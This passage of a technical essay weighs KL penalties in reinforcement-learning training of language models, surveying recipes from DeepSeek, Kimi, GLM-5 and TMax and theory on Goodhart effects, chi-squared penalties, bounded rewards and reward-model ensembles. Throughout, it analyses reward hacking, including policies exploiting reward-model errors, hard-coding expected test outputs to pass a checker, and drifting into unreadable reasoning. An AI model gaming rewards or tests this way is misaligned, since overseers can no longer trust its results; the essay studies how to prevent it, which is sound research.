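The divergence also doesn't always keep growing without a penalty. Lambert plots a GRPO run with β = 0 on the open model OLMo-2-7B, trained directly from the base model for about a million episodes. The reward climbs, while the KL divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates. He calls this a healthy shape. However, this is a single run, and we can't tell from a stable divergence what the policy has learned.

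### Whether the penalty slows learning

The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Liu and colleagues say that removing it may improve performance, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, another early attempt to reproduce R1-Zero. They set β to zero throughout their paper, so they don't test the claim.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics. This suggests that the team compared several settings, but the paper gives no values of β with this finding. The finding also counts against always using or always removing the penalty, since the same model was trained on maths, programming, tool use and general conversation.

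GRPO's treatment of prompts whose responses all get the same score could explain the slowdown. These prompts contribute no gradient from the reward, but the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. During DAPO's training, the share of prompts with only correct responses rose steadily. In a similar run with a penalty, a growing share of prompts would only undo earlier changes. DAPO discards prompts on which all responses pass or all fail, and adding this step raised its AIME score from 42% to 50%. The filter is meant to ensure that every prompt in a batch provides a learning signal, and in a run with a penalty it would also remove the prompts that contribute only the penalty.

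A small penalty should nevertheless reduce the final reward very little if training continues for long enough. At β = 0.05, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of passing by about 485 million. A reference model that passes once in a thousand tries would become a policy that fails about twice in a million. If a run with this penalty levels off at a much lower reward, the cause is more likely to be the training path or the software's implementation of the penalty than the objective itself. Shah and colleagues' experiments make an implementation problem plausible, since the same β gave stable or collapsing runs depending on the KL estimator and where they put it. A developer who gets poor results from one implementation may therefore have learned little about KL penalties in general.

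In all these reports, learning means a rising score on the rule-based reward or on a benchmark. A policy trained without a KL penalty can also learn exploits faster.

### The cost of a reference model

Liu and colleagues are right that removing the penalty saves memory and computation. Training with Adam, a common optimisation method, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages. The reference model, a frozen 16-bit copy, adds 2 bytes per parameter. Calculating the reference model's probabilities takes about a third as much computation as a training update on the same tokens. Sampling the responses also takes computation, but removing the reference model doesn't reduce it.

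This may determine whether a model fits on the available hardware for a small research group, but probably not for a large developer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training stage that uses more than ten other models as teachers. Its software is designed for teachers with trillions of parameters each, and it keeps their weights in central storage and loads them when needed. A company that can do this can also run one reference model if it thinks the penalty is worth having.

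### What developers do

Most published recipes from 2025 and 2026 have no penalty for diverging from a frozen reference model, at least for reasoning. NVIDIA's ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, is an exception.

Kimi, the model series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is harder to classify. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced a model with a trillion parameters, which Moonshot trained by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Its successor K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the launch announcement by Kimi (2026). Lambert states that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Yet the earlier Kimi k1.5 used the squared k2 estimator from the first section, and the formula in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also contains a squared log ratio. For each token, it subtracts

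τ · ( log( π / π_old ) )²

where τ sets the strength and π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of responses.

The two descriptions are compatible because K2.5's penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model, not from a frozen reference model. Moonshot describes a new form of clipping as the difference between this formula and the k1.5 algorithm, which implies that k1.5 already had the squared term.

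A penalty of this kind restrains each round of training but doesn't limit the total. The squared term has the same gradient as a KL penalty of strength β = 2τ towards π_old. Suppose that every round reached its optimum before the next batch. Starting from π₀, the first two rounds would give

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β)

and after T rounds the exponent would be T·r/β. That is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/T towards the original model. Four rounds at β = 1 would turn the three-response example from the first section into its β = 0.25 column, where the policy writes the third response 95% of the time. Twenty rounds would be equivalent to β = 0.05. Real rounds stop well short of their optimum, so the penalty weakens more slowly than this, but it does weaken.

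| Model or recipe | Date | Penalty towards a frozen reference model | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | March 2025 | None | Long reasoning moves far from the starting model |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | None | Rules remove the worry about distributional shift; saves memory and computation |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | None, according to Lambert | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Varies by domain; weak or absent for some, such as maths | Better performance |
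| GLM-5 | February 2026 | None in reasoning training | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | None; squared penalty towards the sampling policy | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | No new value given; settings close to earlier models | – |
| TMax | June 2026 | None | A small penalty lowered reward |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None, according to Lambert | – |

DeepSeek-V4 changed the final stage of training more than it changed the penalty. The company first trains a specialist model for each domain with GRPO, using settings close to those in its earlier work. The report refers in passing to reference models among the models it converts to a more compact number format, which suggests that some of these runs still had a penalty. For V3.2, DeepSeek then combined all the domains in one round of reinforcement learning. For V4 it replaced that round with distillation, in which the final model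 writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. The quantity it minimises is

Σ wᵢ · KL(π‖Eᵢ)

where Eᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight.

Distillation uses the same reverse KL divergence as the penalty, but as the whole objective, and it pulls the policy towards specialist models that reinforcement learning has already changed. If a specialist has learned an exploit, the policy learns it too by matching the specialist's probabilities. Distillation can combine skills without another round of reward maximisation, but any protection against reward hacking has to be applied while the specialists are in training.

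### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Lambert describes a second change, which came with models that use tools over many turns. Developers have started adding restraints again, but these limit the gap between the policy that generated a response and the policy being updated.

The policy that samples responses and the policy being trained are in principle the same model, but they can differ in practice. A task that involves dozens of terminal commands can take a long time, and waiting for the slowest response would leave expensive hardware idle, so many developers run sampling and training at the same time on separate machines. By the time a response reaches the trainer, the policy may have gone through several updates. The two sets of machines also run different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. The update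 relies on the probability that the sampling policy gave each token. If the values it uses are badly wrong, training can become unstable and the reward can collapse.

A KL penalty towards the starting model only indirectly addresses a mismatch between the training and sampling software, and ordinary clipping can miss the mismatch altogether. GLM-5's reasoning training updates on fresh samples, and its clipping ratio compares two probabilities that both come from the training software, so the mismatch doesn't appear in that ratio.

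The GLM-5 team used a method called IcePop to catch mismatches between the training and sampling software. For each token, IcePop divides the probability in the training software by the probability in the sampling software, using the same weights for both. If this ratio is between ½ and 2, the token's contribution to the update is multiplied by it. Otherwise the token contributes nothing. The original version of IcePop also had a KL penalty, which the GLM-5 team removed. The β in their formula is the upper bound of 2, not the strength of a KL penalty.

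DPPO, short for divergence proximal policy optimisation, instead measures the gap as the total variation between the two policies. It treats each token choice as having two outcomes, the sampled token or any other, so the total variation is the difference between the two probabilities of the sampled token. The following comparison uses GLM-5's bounds for IcePop and a DPPO threshold of 0.1, the value in the TMax project discussed below.

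| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | Outside IcePop's bounds | Above DPPO's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 4 | 0.0003 | Yes | No |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.05 | No | No |

The ratio is very sensitive for rare tokens because a tiny numerical difference can multiply their probability several times. DPPO does not respond to these changes, but it does respond to changes in tokens that the policy generates often.

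When training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot drops any token whose log ratio falls outside a fixed interval, whether its advantage is positive or negative. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek drops whole responses, but only those with a negative advantage that the current policy has become much less likely to write. Its engineers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes but can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make.

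These limits make the updates more reliable, but they don't replace the KL penalty as a guard against reward hacking. They don't exclude an exploit that the current policy has just written, and, as with clipping, small steps add up. If one token decides whether a response is an exploit, its probability could grow by a fifth with each batch, from 0.1% to more than 50% in 35 batches, without triggering either limit in the table.

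### The trade-off in TMax

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of restraint in *TMAX*, where they trained small open models to complete tasks in a computer terminal and checked the results with tests. Their main model, which has 9 billion parameters, solves 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 21% before training.

The team's runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Instability increased when tasks took more than 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five. Three changes helped: computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling 32 responses per prompt, and replacing GRPO with DPPO. A small KL penalty also made the collapse less severe, but the reward was lower overall than in runs without it. Lambert, a co-author, describes this as a trade-off, and the final recipe uses β = 0.

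This is some of the most direct evidence from a developer on what the penalty does in long tool-using runs, and it supports both sides. A penalty towards the starting model reduced a problem that seems to come largely from mismatches with the sampling policy, but it also lowered training reward. The team reports the comparison in a single sentence, without giving β or the size of either effect. The lower reward is also hard to interpret, because a model judge later found that most of the original tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution.

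The choice of β = 0 also fits how the team selected its models. They evaluated each run every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark. A run that improves quickly and then collapses can still produce a good model this way, so making the collapse milder helps little. It would help more in longer runs, which Ivison and colleagues expect would improve their results considerably if they could keep the runs stable.

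## The case that KL divergence is the wrong safeguard

Supporters of a firm penalty use KL divergence as a rough measure of danger, since they trust the reward less as the policy moves away from the reference model. Some researchers think this is the wrong measure. KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so a policy can occasionally write something extremely strange and still have a very low KL divergence from the reference model.

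### The price of a rare exploit

Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that it moves a share α of its probability to one particular response. If the reference model gives that response a much smaller probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

α · log(α/q) + (1 − α) · log(1 − α)

For α = 1% and q = one in a million, this comes to 0.08 nats. The β = 1 policy in the three-response example was 0.30 nats from its reference model, although every response it produced had a probability of at least 10% under the reference model.

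The gain in average proxy reward depends on the score of the strange response. If ordinary responses score about 0 and the strange one scores 13.8, the average rises by 0.14. If the strange one scores 1,000, the average rises by 10, but the KL divergence is 0.08 nats in both cases.

If a response from the reference model scores above t with probability e^(−t), one response in a million scores above 13.8. If the probability is 1/t², one in a million scores above 1,000. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. The 1/t² distribution is heavy-tailed, while the exponential distribution, e^(−t), and the normal distribution are light-tailed.

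When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can make the same gain at a lower KL divergence by choosing rarer, higher-scoring responses. In each row below, the policy gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward by moving 10/t of its probability to responses that score above t.

| Score t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
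| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0013 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.00002 |

With the exponential distribution, a gain of 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats, whichever responses the policy favours.

### Heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If V is light-tailed, a tiny KL budget can hardly change its average, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops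 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With heavy-tailed rewards, a stronger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. The normalising constant Z in the closed-form optimum is infinite for every positive penalty coefficient β, so there is no best policy, and the penalised objective can grow without bound.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still raise the true reward. They worry more about a fixed limit on KL divergence. A policy at that limit can make its exploits more extreme only by reducing divergence elsewhere, either by writing exploits less often or by letting its other responses get worse. They expect the second option to increase the proxy reward more once that reward is large, but their argument for this is informal.

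They also prove a more encouraging result for light tails. If X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Suppose, for example, that X and V are both normal with variance 1. The factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), which tilts the distributions of the true reward and the error separately. At β = 1, the policy gains 1 point of true reward and is 1 nat from the reference model. At β = 0.1, it gains 10 points and is 100 nats away. Half of the divergence comes from raising the error instead of the true reward, but the true reward never falls as β shrinks.

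Neither theorem supports a firm penalty, because with heavy-tailed errors the penalty doesn't protect the true reward, and with light-tailed, independent errors a weaker penalty is better. Real errors are probably not independent, though, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. The true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is zero except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a response with a very high score almost certainly has a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, so selecting for higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1.

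Changing the method of optimisation doesn't remove the problem either. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward eventually returns to the reference model's level. If the error is independent but sufficiently light-tailed, the average true reward grows without limit.

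### Tails of real reward models

To find out which case is closer to practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy that starts from a working language model rarely writes random tokens.

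Sampling reveals little about one-in-a-billion responses, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the one-in-a-million example, by contrast, 0.08 nats raised the average reward by 10 points.

These tests suggest that the heavy-tail theorem doesn't describe ordinary reward models, but they covered only two models and a tiny fraction of possible responses. A light-tailed total score also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. If the error is light-tailed, something else must explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the explanation is dependence between error and true reward. The overoptimised summaries in Stiennon and colleagues'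 work don't fit the heavy-tail pattern either, because that policy had drifted very far and its fault was common.

More recent work leaves the question partly open. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they discuss an attack called TOMPA, which searches for meaningless token patterns that score abnormally high. The KL argument depends on how likely the reference model is to write such a pattern, as well as on how high the pattern scores.

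### Penalising large probability ratios

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a 10,000-fold increase contributes only 9.2 nats, multiplied by how often the policy writes the response. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y)/ref(y) − 1 )

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-response example at β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
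| 1% of probability moved to a one-in-a-million response | 0.08 | 100 |

The two measures rank these policies in opposite order. In the earlier table of increasingly rare exploits, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for a chi-squared penalty because this divergence limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses is at most

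ε · √(1 + χ²)

Suppose the reward model is right about everything except the one-in-a-million response, which it overrates by 1,000 points. Then ε is 1, and the bound for the policy that writes this response 1% of the time is √101, or 10.05. The reward model's actual average error on that policy's responses is 10. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the difference in reward between two responses, which is what preference data measure.

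Their penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. At the optimum, a response's probability can rise by at most a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of possible rewards. With KL alone, the factor can be as large as e^(R/β). In the earlier example of a rare bad response that the reward model overrates by five points, with β = 0.5, the policy produces that response 96% of the time with KL alone and less than 1% of the time with the combined penalty.

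The combined penalty suppresses rare good responses just as strongly. Suppose the reference model solves a maths problem once in a thousand tries and a correct answer earns 1 point. With a KL penalty alone at β = 0.05, the optimal model almost always solves it. With the combined penalty at the same β, the optimal model solves it only 1.8% of the time. A developer who wanted a 99% success rate would have to weaken the penalty to about β = 0.001.

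Huang and colleagues tested their method by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or newly sampled responses. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | KL only (DPO) | KL and chi-squared |
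|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual DPO setting in the first row, the methods are practically tied. The combined penalty does much better when β is too small or training goes on too long. Part of this advantage comes from the combined penalty simply being stronger, since it kept the policy closer to the reference model at the same β.

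### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that covers both learned and hand-written rewards. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, on the reference model's behaviour. Measure each reward's gain over the reference model in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

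If ρ is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true gain is at least 1. At a divergence of 100, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 6. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. A developer who can't measure the true reward has to guess that correlation.

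Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in an RLHF experiment, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. For each penalty, they tried several strengths and reported the median of five runs at the best strength.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The difference between them was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so the experiment is better evidence for using some penalty than for replacing KL divergence.

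Laidlaw and colleagues' tests outside language show a different weakness of the usual penalty. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Training with a penalty on the choice of action at each step did not improve on the reference policy, whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared divergence. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each combination of glucose level and dose worked much better with both divergences. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

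Zhang and colleagues study a related family, the Rényi divergences, whose order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the proxy gain finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards on which a KL budget fails. They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards they made heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10, which could turn a 2 into 1,024. A larger reward model supplied a "gold" score that training did not use. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties, the gold score rose and levelled off. This supports the theory, but the team had to create the heavy tails, and using β = 1 for every divergence doesn't make the penalties equally strong.

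### Bounded rewards

Another remedy is to bound the reward. If no response can score above 1 and ordinary responses score about 0, moving 1% of probability to an exploit can raise the average reward by at most about 0.01, however rare the exploit was. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their heavy-tail failure, but it can fail to match the goal. For example, a trading system with a bounded reward is not penalized for further losses, however large, once its reward reaches the lower limit.

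*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each response with one from the reference model. The policy's reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge would prefer its response. A response that scores 5 points higher than the reference response gets a reward of 0.993, and no response can get more than 1. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to improve on the reference model but almost none to pursue extreme scores.

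They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's answers with its answers from before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and are corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
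| Probability of beating the reference response | 70.8% |

The failure of clipping shows that a limit on each score isn't enough. The running mean can rise during training, and the clipping limit rises with it.

The results also don't show that bounded rewards make the KL penalty unnecessary. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 on the original score improved the win rate too, and compressing the reward into a range of 1 makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward at any given β. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more stable training of PPO's baseline network, and their method helped less with GRPO, which has no such network.

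### Ensembles of reward models

If a policy exploits one reward model's mistakes, other reward models may not share them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combines their scores in three ways. Suppose four models give a response 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 12. The first method takes the mean, which is 4, so the mistake still raises the score. The second takes the minimum, which is 2, so the mistake has no effect. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiplier of 0.5, the result is 4 − 0.5 · 16 = −4, so the response is penalized for the disagreement.

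They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble's minimum and variance methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times stronger (β = 0.2), which clearly lowered the true reward.

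Ensembles can take a lot of compute because every model has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute needed by giving one network three output layers. In the paper's test, PPO with this network reached a true reward similar to PPO with three separate models, and higher than PPO with a single ordinary model.

Neither design helps if all the scores share the same error. Five models trained on Stiennon and colleagues' data could all learn the same bias towards pleas for advice, and their agreement would make the biased scores look reliable.

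Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look for reward hacking inside the policy instead. They measure how much the total size of the activations falls across the network's final layer, and penalise the policy when this drop differs from the starting model's. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred their 8-billion-parameter model in 51% of comparisons and one trained with a KL penalty in 20%, with the rest tied. Their method still relies on a reference model, but it restricts the policy's internal activity and leaves its output probabilities freer to change.

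### The case for keeping KL divergence

The defenders' best evidence comes from measurements of real reward models, because a policy can't gain unlimited proxy reward on a small KL budget if rewards are light-tailed. The KL penalty also performed nearly as well as the chi-squared penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, and adding a small KL penalty to Coste and colleagues' ensembles completed their protection against reward hacking. None of this shows that the penalty is the main reason RLHF works. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is, and Gao and colleagues' penalty sweep, taken at face value, is another reason to doubt it.

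KL divergence also takes little compute to estimate. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* that the k3 estimator needs only sampled tokens and varies less than a simple estimate, although developers still have to get its gradient right.

Chi-squared divergence is much harder to use on long responses because probability ratios multiply from token to token. The divergence is at least e^KL − 1. Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarisation policy ended 14 nats from its reference model, which implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.2 million. Under the type of bound Huang and colleagues use, the average error could grow more than a thousandfold, although people liked the summaries. At 100 nats, a plausible distance for long reasoning, the divergence exceeds 10⁴³. A developer could apply the penalty to each token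 separately, but would lose the simple guarantee for whole responses.

Lambert observes that most RLHF implementations still use KL divergence in 2026, while many other regularisers have appeared in one version of a method and disappeared in the next. Habit may be part of the reason, but the pattern also suggests that the alternatives have not improved results enough to justify their complexity.

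### When the reward is pass or fail

A score of 0 or 1 is bounded, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply. The light-tail theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires a true reward with no upper limit. But the program that checks answers can still pass a wrong answer, and KL divergence doesn't distinguish a false pass from a correct one.

Suppose the reference model hard-codes the expected test outputs once in ten tries and writes a correct program once in a million. A policy that always hard-codes the outputs has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference model, while one that always writes a correct program has a divergence of 13.8 nats. Both earn a reward of 1, so the KL penalty favours the exploit. A chi-squared penalty favours it far more strongly, with divergences of 9 and 999,999.

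## The case for a small penalty to protect what no reward measures

Suppose an answer checker never makes a mistake, so a policy gains nothing from a wrong answer. The checker still scores only the final answer, which may come after thousands of tokens of reasoning. The score is the same whether that reasoning is in clear English, a mixture of English and Chinese, or a shorthand that nobody can follow.

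The difference matters to people who read the reasoning. A student may want to learn from the solution, and a developer may want to check whether the model solved a coding task or only found a way to pass the tests without solving it.

A KL penalty ties the policy to the reference model, which already has many of the qualities that matter. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the reference model encodes fluency and a general sense of which responses are reasonable. A developer who instead wrote a separate rule for each quality would have to think of them all in advance.

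### A very small penalty and none at all

With a pass-or-fail reward, the closed-form optimum keeps the passing responses in the same proportions as the reference model. *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) proves that as β shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its passing responses. At β = 0 the objective is just the pass rate, so every policy that always passes is equally good.

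| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum as β approaches 0 | One of many optima at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correct, mixed languages | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wrong, clear | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Write p for the reference model's pass rate and ref⁺ for the reference model restricted to passing responses, so that ref(y) = p · ref⁺(y) for each of them. For any policy that always passes,

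KL(π‖ref) = log(1/p) + KL(π‖ref⁺)

The first term is the smallest KL divergence a policy can have if it always passes, which is log 10 = 2.3 nats in the table. The second is the extra divergence from changing how the policy writes its correct answers. It is zero only if the policy writes them in the same proportions as the reference model, so even a tiny penalty favours ref⁺ over every other policy that always passes.

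The preference can be extremely weak, though. In this example, always mixing languages adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that is 0.0023 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. If mixing languages raised the pass rate by even a quarter of a percentage point, the gain would exceed the penalty.

Sampling noise can also make clear or mixed answers more common, even though both earn the same reward, because one kind happened to turn up in more of the successful samples. Without a penalty, nothing pushes the proportions back. With β = 0.001 and the k3 estimator in the loss, the penalty's push on a token whose probability has risen tenfold has a weight of 0.0009, while the advantage on that token is about 1 in size if half the responses pass. On tokens that don't affect correctness, the advantages average out over many batches, but within any one batch they are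 far larger than the penalty.

Critics of the penalty can reply that training starts at the reference model and reweights that model's responses, rather than picking a policy at random from all those that always pass. Lambert describes this as implicit regularisation, in which a model that learns from its own samples tends to end up near its starting point, even at β = 0. If so, removing a tiny penalty does less harm than the formula suggests.

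### DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a penalty

The best-known example of reasoning that became hard to read is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, describes the model's two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response.

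R1-Zero had a KL penalty, so a missing one is not to blame. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it had 26 periods, each with its own reference model.

By the same calculation as for Kimi K2.5, a policy that reached the optimum in every period would end at the optimum for a penalty of about 0.00004 (0.001/26) towards the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence, but notes that it doesn't describe the path that training takes.

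At those ideal optima, resets would not harm readability, because each period would leave the proportions among correct answers unchanged. Real training can change them, and each reset then makes the changed proportions the new standard. Suppose the share of correct answers that mix languages starts at 1% and grows by a tenth of its current value each period. After 26 periods it is about 12%, even though the reference model was never more than 400 steps old.

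DeepSeek's engineers used the resets to balance the policy's freedom to explore against the stability of training, not to preserve language. They expected the policy to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

R1-Zero therefore shows that a weak penalty with frequent resets doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. We can't tell from it how much worse the text would have been at β = 0, or whether β = 0.05 with no resets would have kept it readable. The original model was also a doubtful standard for readable text. DeepSeek-V3-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. A strong penalty would have preserved the mixing along with the model's fluency.

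NVIDIA's ProRL also combined a KL penalty with reference resets in a long training run. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites it for the finding that models can develop new behaviour when they train on tasks that are new to them. A penalty with resets evidently allows this, but the resets also allow the model to change how it writes its reasoning.

Every five steps, Zhang's own method checks whether the policy has caught up with the reference model, and resets the reference only if the average divergence per token has fallen below 0.02 nats. The reference is also better than a plain copy of the policy. The experiment uses a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers four times, and the method extrapolates from the first pass through the last to improve the reference's predictions. With β = 0.01, a model with 1.4 billion parameters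 averaged 64.2% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for GRPO without a penalty. The comparison is based on one run of each method, and the benchmarks measure only accuracy, but it suggests that a KL term can help a model learn if the reference is good enough.

### A reward for using one language

To make R1, the successor to R1-Zero, more readable, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then added a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the target language. A response with 80% of its words in that language gets 0.8 points, so the model could gain another 0.2 by switching entirely, a far stronger incentive than the 0.0023 points in the example above.

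To measure this reward's effects, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency fell steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Maths performance was comparable, but the reward slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer the more readable text.

The main model's scores are harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report in *Nature*, gives results for each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

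| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After training on readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Maths scores fell sharply after training on the readable examples, and Guo and colleagues blame the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The stages differ in too many ways to say how much of that gap comes from making the output readable. R1-Zero also scored low on following instructions and answering general questions, but its base model had never been trained as an assistant, so those scores aren't evidence that a weak penalty did damage.

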